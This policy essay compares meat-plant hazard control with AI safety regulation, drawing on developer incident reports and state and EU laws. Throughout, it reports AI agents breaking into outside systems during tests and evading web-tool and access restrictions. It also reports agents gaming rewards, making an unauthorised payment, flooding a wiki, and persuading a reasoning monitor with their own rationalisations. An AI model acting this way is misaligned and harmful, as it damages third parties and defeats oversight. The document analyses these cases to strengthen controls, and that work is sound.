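Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives mild examples of unintended actions. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the four break-ins during its cyber tests.

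The company would next identify what causes the hazard. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a disproportionate share of misbehaviour comes from faulty training tasks, which either let a model cheat or can't be solved without cheating. Another cause is an opportunity to misbehave, such as an internet connection that someone left open by mistake. The table sets out control points for both causes.

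| Control point | Critical limit | Who monitors it | Corrective action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and tasks | Every task has passed review since it last changed, with no unresolved warning about cheating | An automated reviewer, with a person deciding on each warning | Remove the task and go back to a copy of the model saved before it practised on it | Review history and the reason for each dismissed warning |
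| Approval for internal use | No unauthorised action in 3,000 varied test runs | The alignment testing team | Keep staff from using the model, find the cause and retrain | Transcripts and a list of the situations tested |
| Sandbox and permissions | The only outside connection is to the model itself, and the agent has only the passwords its task requires | An automatic check before every run | Cancel the run and search all runs since the last good check | Time, settings and result of each check |
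| Live monitoring | The monitor screens every action before it takes effect, and a person answers each alert within 10 minutes | Security staff on duty | Stop the agent and cancel its passwords | Actions, alerts and response times |
| Release to customers | Safeguards run on every account except those on a signed list | The release team, by comparing traffic with safeguard logs daily | Suspend the uncovered accounts | Daily coverage and exemptions |

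Several of these corrective actions have precedents. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems and let those back in only after someone had fixed them. Since the summer, a live monitor has blocked attempts to escape from test environments, ended the task and alerted a person.

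The sandbox check is the most like reading a thermometer, because a computer can do it in seconds and the answer is yes or no. It would also have mattered, because Anthropic believes the four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But correct settings don't guarantee that a sandbox will hold. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic therefore asks outside evaluators to have the model try to break out before the real test begins, under close supervision and without internet access.

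The approval limit is weaker. A model that passed 3,000 runs without a failure could still take unauthorised actions in about one run in 1,000, so the company could not rely on this step alone.

For verification, someone outside these teams could plant an off-limits password on a dummy server and see whether the monitor blocks the agent from using it and how quickly a person responds. The verifier would also reread the dismissed warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

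### How this differs from a safety framework

A developer's safety framework mainly ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are, whereas a meat plant's HACCP plan sets a measurable limit for each step of production and names the person who checks it.

OpenAI's safety practices overlap in places with a meat plant's hazard control plan. In May 2026 the company published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Under this framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from hacking, from loss of control over AI, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That is a form of hazard analysis, though OpenAI describes its approach as early-stage. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes an incident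 response plan in which staff contain a problem and look for its root cause, much like corrective action in a meat plant. OpenAI also has to consider at least every six months whether its published safety reports need updating, while a meat plant must reassess its plan at least once a year.

The frameworks focus on much larger harms than the hazard in the illustration. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It says OpenAI's safeguards also address smaller risks. None of the agent incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 came close to the threshold for severe harm.

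An auditor looking for control points would learn more from Anthropic's August account of its training tasks and monitors than from a list of ability levels. But the company wrote the account after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the account contains few measurable limits for an auditor to check.

### Cooking has a known kill rate

In laboratory measurements, heating roast beef to 145°F for four minutes reduces Salmonella by a factor of about three million. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is training it to behave well.

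*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The researchers tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
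| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 3% |
| The same approach with almost three times as much text | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging. The training examples showed an AI advising a person who faced a dilemma, but the training carried over to tests in which the AI itself faced the dilemma and could act. It needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the large set of test-like examples. The resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

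Training on examples resembling the tests reduced misconduct in the tests but not on separate audit measures. A developer that used the test score as its critical limit might therefore approve a model that still misbehaved elsewhere, much as a meat plant might approve an undercooked roast if it heated only the part around the thermometer.

Even the best training reduced misconduct by a factor of about 22, on one family of tests. That figure and the three million for roast beef measure different things, so the size of the gap means little. The more important difference is that food scientists know the conditions under which the cooking figure holds, including the humidity of the oven, while researchers can't yet state such conditions for alignment training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different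 values, depending on earlier training on texts about how they should behave. This makes alignment training harder to validate, just as cooking would be if the same oven setting killed Salmonella in one herd's beef but not in another's.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic about how far such training carries over. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who saw one kind of training carry over and another fail to. Together, the two accounts suggest that a developer has to test each method and can't assume it works outside the tests.

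*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more optimistic evidence. AI agents searched for training methods against ten known problems, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Many early HACCP plans failed similarly, because they left out the hazard that mattered.

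### Can several weak safeguards add up to a strong one?

A chicken plant has no step that kills all the Salmonella, so it combines several treatments that each remove some. An AI developer might hope to combine safeguards in the same way. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten would together miss only one in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten if the same actions got past all of them.

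Anthropic has evidence that a model's failure and a safeguard's failure can be connected. It ran its monitors on the records of its three main break-ins, a little like an inoculation study on meat. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the safeguards on a public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three break-ins. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event missed the most serious case. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the reasoning it used to excuse its actions also persuaded the monitor.

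Three cases are also very few for a validation study. If the cases were independent, a safeguard that blocked all three could still have a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Other ways in which AI differs from meat

A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, which bacteria cannot do. In the illustrative plan, this mainly weakens the approval step, but not the check on whether a sandbox has an open internet connection, since that does not depend on whether the model detects a test.

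AI models also change faster than meat products. Once a plant has validated its cooking step, it can make the same roast beef for years. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. Even unchanged safeguards can become less effective as models change. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer would therefore need to validate a monitor again for each new model, even if it worked on the previous one.

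Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation partly because AI changes rapidly and a company that writes its own plan can revise it quickly. But the company can revise the plan faster than anyone can check that the new version works.

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects to treating AI like an ordinary product because it can do serious harm during development, before any product test, and because tests of a finished system don't reliably predict how it will behave later. A HACCP-style plan would partly address this objection, since it begins with training and covers internal use. It wouldn't solve the problem with tests, because validating the plan would depend partly on them.

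The worst AI failure could also be larger than the worst failure at a meat plant. FSIS can accept Salmonella on one chicken in ten because cooking provides further protection and each contaminated bird can harm only a few people. HACCP also relies on a plant being able to correct its mistakes, for example by holding back an undercooked batch. But an AI agent's action may take effect immediately, and Korzekwa warns that an advanced system with internet access might copy itself elsewhere. A hazard control plan therefore suits break-ins like those of 2026 better than an irreversible catastrophe. A company can use small incidents to improve its controls, but it may learn little from them about how those controls would perform against a much more capable model.

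### What would count as illness surveillance?

Public health agencies can count sick people to find out that a plant's controls have failed. The closest equivalent for the hazard in the AI developer's plan is a count of unauthorised actions by AI agents, including actions taken inside the company.

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing incidents of AI agents going rogue under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later, its page listed 19 incidents. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, a model made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September, at least 67 days later.

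The reports can help a company find a weak control point. One agent bypassed access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, despite repeatedly questioning whether this was ethical. An automated grader then marked some of its answers correct, so training could have rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

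Reporting can still come too late for the victim. Forlini reports that OpenAI added four June incidents in October, three of which it had learned about only in August or September. A website owner who had also missed the breach would have had no reason during those months to look for the weakness or check whether anyone else had used it. A useful register would give separate dates for when the agent acted, when the company noticed, when it told the victim and when it told the public, so that readers could tell slow detection from slow disclosure.

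A company may also leave out cases it knows about. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki, which had received roughly 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki case doesn't clearly fit either category.

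Outside registers don't depend on one company's choices, but they cover only what somebody has made public. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to help classify events from press articles. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) treats the deletions as an incident because users suffered real harm. Yet OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) states that no direct harm had occurred, even though its summary mentions breaches at Hugging Face and another company. A count based on such labels would depend heavily on what the classifier treats as harm.

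None of these lists gives a rate. Suppose a company finds 10 unauthorised actions in a million agent runs one year and 20 in 10 million the next. The count has doubled even though the rate has fallen by 80 per cent. To calculate the rate, an outsider needs to know how many runs the company searched, what the agents were able to do in them, and how many cases the search was likely to miss. FoodNet reduces a similar problem by contacting every clinical laboratory in its areas instead of waiting for reports. Anthropic came closer to this when it searched past tests after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes. But that first search found only three of the four break-ins now known.

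Finding the cause of an incident takes longer than counting incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators should examine the tools an agent used, its written reasoning and how its developer trained it, and the developer holds much of this information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page technical account after the break-in, and that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day.

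Early explanations can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described Claude's break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. Investigators later reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model still took offensive actions in most of these reruns and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the break-ins partly to recklessness and biased reasoning. The July explanation implied that the sandbox was the main control point to fix, but the later one implies that training is one too.

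## Which approach do AI laws take, and what do scholars recommend?

Most laws on frontier AI are management-based. They require a developer to publish a plan for controlling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but they let the developer choose its own tests and pass marks. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. The US federal government has instead focused on getting access to models before release, under an officially voluntary framework.

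### The main rules

The European Union's AI Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that this does not mean quite the same as "frontier model", the usual American term. The act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. All three states also single out large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

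| Law | In force | Testing | Safety plan | Outside audit | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | August 2025 | The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | Not in the act, but its code of practice calls for outside evaluators | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No set tests | Published framework | Not required | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
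| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No set tests | Published framework | Not required | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with plans and audits from January 2028 | No set tests | Published framework | Every year | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |

The EU act comes closest to requiring output inspection, but it sets no score that a model must reach. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in some of the detail. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code or in some other way. Those that sign agree to write a safety framework. They also agree to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. As adopted in 2024, the act let the European Commission start fining these developers in August 2026.

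In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. The approach is partly meant to collect evidence for later laws, because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. They also say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Two contributors have since joined AI developers, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

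Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it without naming the companies, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. Anonymity may make companies more willing to report, but it also removes the pressure of publicity, which seems to have worked on chicken plants.

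The reporting deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. The difference between three days and 15 therefore hardly matters if the company takes more than two months to notice, as OpenAI did with one unauthorised payment.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03 per cent of that revenue. The EU can fine the same company up to 3 per cent, which would be $300 million.

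Even so, the state laws may shape practice across the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models everywhere.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

The Illinois law requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explain every deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as part of a wider shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended.

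The audit is mostly verification in the HACCP sense, not validation. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that auditors will confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A framework must cover certain subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the company sets those thresholds. If it sets them too high, an auditor could still truthfully report full compliance. The early HACCP plans that left out the main pathogen had the same weakness.

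The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Publishing the report gives some protection, but nobody is required to repeat part of the auditor's work. The law requires auditors to follow accepted standards and best practice, but frontier AI auditing is too new to have much of either. One auditor might work at the lowest AI Assurance Level and another at the second, and both could call the result an independent audit.

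Auditors who interview staff will get some help from the act's whistleblower rules, which bar developers from punishing covered employees who disclose violations. But the rules may not protect someone in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, since answering an evaluator's questions may not count as disclosing a violation.

### California's voluntary verifiers

California has chosen to regulate the auditors themselves. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

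No developer has to use these organisations. The office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, calls the framework voluntary. The registry could still make competent auditors easier to find. But companies that expect a good result are the most likely to volunteer, so favourable assessments would be weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The USDA had this problem when it tested new inspection methods in plants that had volunteered.

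A new California bill, the Assure Act, would go much further. It would place outside safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 7 December 2026) and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

### Federal testing before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, concluded that the US now has a licensing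 system in practice.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) similarly complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly blocks releases using criteria it has not specified. The Information reported in early November that officials were refusing to release information about the framework. Meat plants know that FSIS allows five positive samples in 51, so they can work to meet the limit and outsiders can judge whether it is strict enough. Neither is possible with an unpublished standard for AI models, though a government might reasonably keep some details of its tests secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them.

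### The argument for management-based rules

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied for any regulator to write one design rule or one test that covers every use. AI recommends films, finds tumours and steers cars, and its failures can lead to anything from a cancelled subscription to a fatal crash. They therefore want each company to manage the risks of its own systems, with the regulator or an outside auditor reviewing the work.

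They would set stricter requirements for systems that are riskier or have caused trouble before. A company might then have to monitor more often, disclose more test results or get the regulator's approval for its plan. Requiring approval would go beyond HACCP, which lets plants use their plans without prior approval. The scholars also accept fixed rules where a risk is well understood. For example, a regulator could require every chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves.

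As evidence, they cite research finding that toxic air pollution fell in states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and the study of the Food and Drug Administration's juice rule. Both support management-based regulation in general, but neither is about AI or meat. They also suggest that an outside review might have led Uber to do more night-time testing before one of its self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. That is plausible, but it is a guess about one accident.

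Coglianese had been more cautious in an earlier essay in The Regulatory Review, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the evidence for long-term benefits is less clear and that a company's risk management can turn into routine paperwork. He also noted that a performance standard requiring AI to be "safe" would not settle how safe is safe enough.

The argument from variety is weaker for frontier developers than for AI as a whole. There are only a few frontier developers, and governments already run the same hacking tests on several companies' models. A regulator could not reduce a general-purpose model's safety to one number, but it could set a limit for one dangerous ability, as FSIS does for one kind of bacteria. Coglianese and Crum's exception for well-understood risks could allow such a limit.

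*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, takes a similar position on the state laws. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law also needs a trigger, the condition that decides who must obey it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the trigger should be a feature of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They also want the rules to cover the company's activities as a whole. Dean Ball was about to join the White House's science office when they wrote the paper and now works at OpenAI.

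They first argue that the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to danger. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that relied on this measure, in September 2024. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to the time it spent working on each question. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

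Computing is also hard to count. A regulator has to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing that produced artificial training data. Different states could decide differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

Basing legal limits on training computation has some merit. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for a given type of model, training computation is strongly correlated with ability. Computation is also fairly easy to measure, and a high limit exempts small firms. But the correlation helps less when developers change how they build models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could once track progress by watching who bought enormous quantities of chips and energy, because larger training runs predictably produced better models.

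Recent evidence supports Ball and Ramakrishnan on this point. In his December post on perplexity, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. California and Illinois require a transparency report only for models above that threshold, so a developer could release a leading model without having to publish one.

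Their second argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep a model under control. Two models can be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that has no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Tests of either model alone might be reassuring, but the company has to make sure that the agent cannot use the weaker model.

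They also warn against a law that applies only once a model shows a dangerous property, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for one. Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning predicts the same behaviour.

Most of the support for the proposal comes from an analogy with banking. American law regulates drugs mainly one product at a time, but it regulates banks largely as companies. A drug rarely becomes riskier because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, whereas a mistake inside a bank can quickly make a safe product dangerous. AI is more like banking, since a developer can retrain a model or remove a safeguard after release. The comparison does not show that bank regulation works well, and Ball and Ramakrishnan offer no measurements of how entity-based rules perform.

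They answer one objection, that a company could split itself up to stay below the spending limit, by pointing out that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one. They have no good answer to the objection that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, rules for the biggest spenders will miss many of the people who could cause harm.

The state laws combine the two approaches, with a computing threshold for the model and a revenue threshold for the company. Spending would be a better measure than revenue, because a start-up could spend billions of dollars training an extremely capable model before it sold anything, and it would escape the duties that apply only to large developers.

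Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be. The options they list range from simple disclosure to site licences and constant inspection like those for nuclear power plants. A supporter of licensing could therefore accept their whole argument and propose licensing the developer.

### Should a model need permission before release?

The best argument for compulsory approval is that a company's own plan may be inadequate even if the company follows it. ARI says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. This is truer of the American laws than of the EU's, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks. ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. If so, publishing a commitment is not enough to make a company keep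 it, and ARI wants an enforceable federal standard.

Forum AI, in *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework*, argues from history, beginning with the meatpackers of 1906. It compares people who use AI, who cannot see how a model works, to customers who could not tell what was in a sealed can. Its strongest example is Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose manufacturer tested the appearance, fragrance and flavour but not the safety. The product killed more than 100 people in 1937, and Congress then required companies to prove that drugs were safe before selling them.

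These cases support checks by someone other than the seller, but not Forum AI's proposal of certification by private bodies. The 1906 meat law relied on government inspectors, and private auditors later missed the problems at the Peanut Corporation of America. Forum AI's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from private certification. The history also stops too early to show what the checks should be, because the inspectors of 1906 had no way to find Salmonella.

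A drug regulator can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who did not, but a regulator deciding whether to approve an AI model would have to rely on tests that the model may recognise and that cover only some of its uses. Approval before release still has one advantage over later enforcement, because a developer can't recall model weights that people have downloaded, whereas a meat plant can recall a bad batch.

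Korzekwa objects to any system that relies mainly on a check before release. He illustrates the weakness of tests with examples. A simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. In another experiment, simulated organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stopped reproducing there, which hid the behaviour the researcher was trying to remove.

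Those systems were tiny compared with today's models. In 2023, Korzekwa also had little direct evidence for his other claim, that AI could do serious harm during development. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents and Claude are better evidence because they began during tests. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented them.

Korzekwa does not propose an alternative, and he accepts that product-safety rules could be part of a wider system. His objection is a good reason not to rely only on the federal framework, which gives the government access shortly before release. It is weaker against the Illinois law, which requires a developer's plan to cover the risks of using models internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

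### Should governments do the checking themselves?

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, eight American and one European, to see when public bodies or private firms do the auditing. Public bodies tended to do more where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, audits were expensive and auditors needed sensitive information. Private firms tended to do more where there were many companies to audit and the methods were standard.

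Applied to AI, this means that government bodies, or experts they appoint, would run the tests that require access to a model's internals or could reveal how to build a weapon. Private auditors under public supervision would handle governance, most security audits and routine benchmarks. Stein and colleagues would let companies choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standard. Frontier AI meets neither condition, so on this view the Illinois law gives developers too much control.

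They also scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as possible harm and the cost of checking. Using each industry's staffing rate, they estimated how many public staff an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue would need.

| American system | Average score | Public staff who work on audits | Same rate for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
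| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude that a large country would need hundreds of public auditors, partly because a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people. They acknowledge that the figures are rough. Even among the three highest-scoring systems, the estimate ranges from 100 to 2,000. AI's score could be anywhere from 1.7, below power grids, to 2.86, above nuclear plants. The scoring also relies on crude proxies, such as using the length of international standards to measure how uncertain the risks are.

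A more basic limit is that the study describes who does the checking, not whether it works. Aviation, one of its examples of heavy public involvement, shows that a system can be public in law but depend on the company in practice. Forum AI uses aviation as a warning because the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees act on its behalf before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

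The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers existing public institutions poorly equipped to evaluate frontier AI. The UK's AISI is a partial counterexample. It tests unreleased models and has built some of the hardest hacking exercises, but one of its own tests harmed outsiders.

Cato points instead to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American securities firms under government supervision. A separate article in Lawfare describes an AI version whose rules every frontier developer would have to obey. Companies could appeal its decisions to a federal agency and then to the courts. According to the article, the executive branch is actively considering the idea.

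*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a looser version that Ball has proposed. Government would license private oversight bodies and review their licences periodically, but otherwise leave them largely free to choose their methods. He presents this as a temporary arrangement until people know more about the risks.

Either kind of body could hire experts more easily than a government agency and change its rules faster. But the industry could come to control its own regulator. To prevent this, Lawfare recommends carefully designing the body's governance and the supervising agency's powers. That would be harder than in finance because there are so few frontier developers. Each would have a large say, and the body would struggle to function if any of them stopped cooperating.
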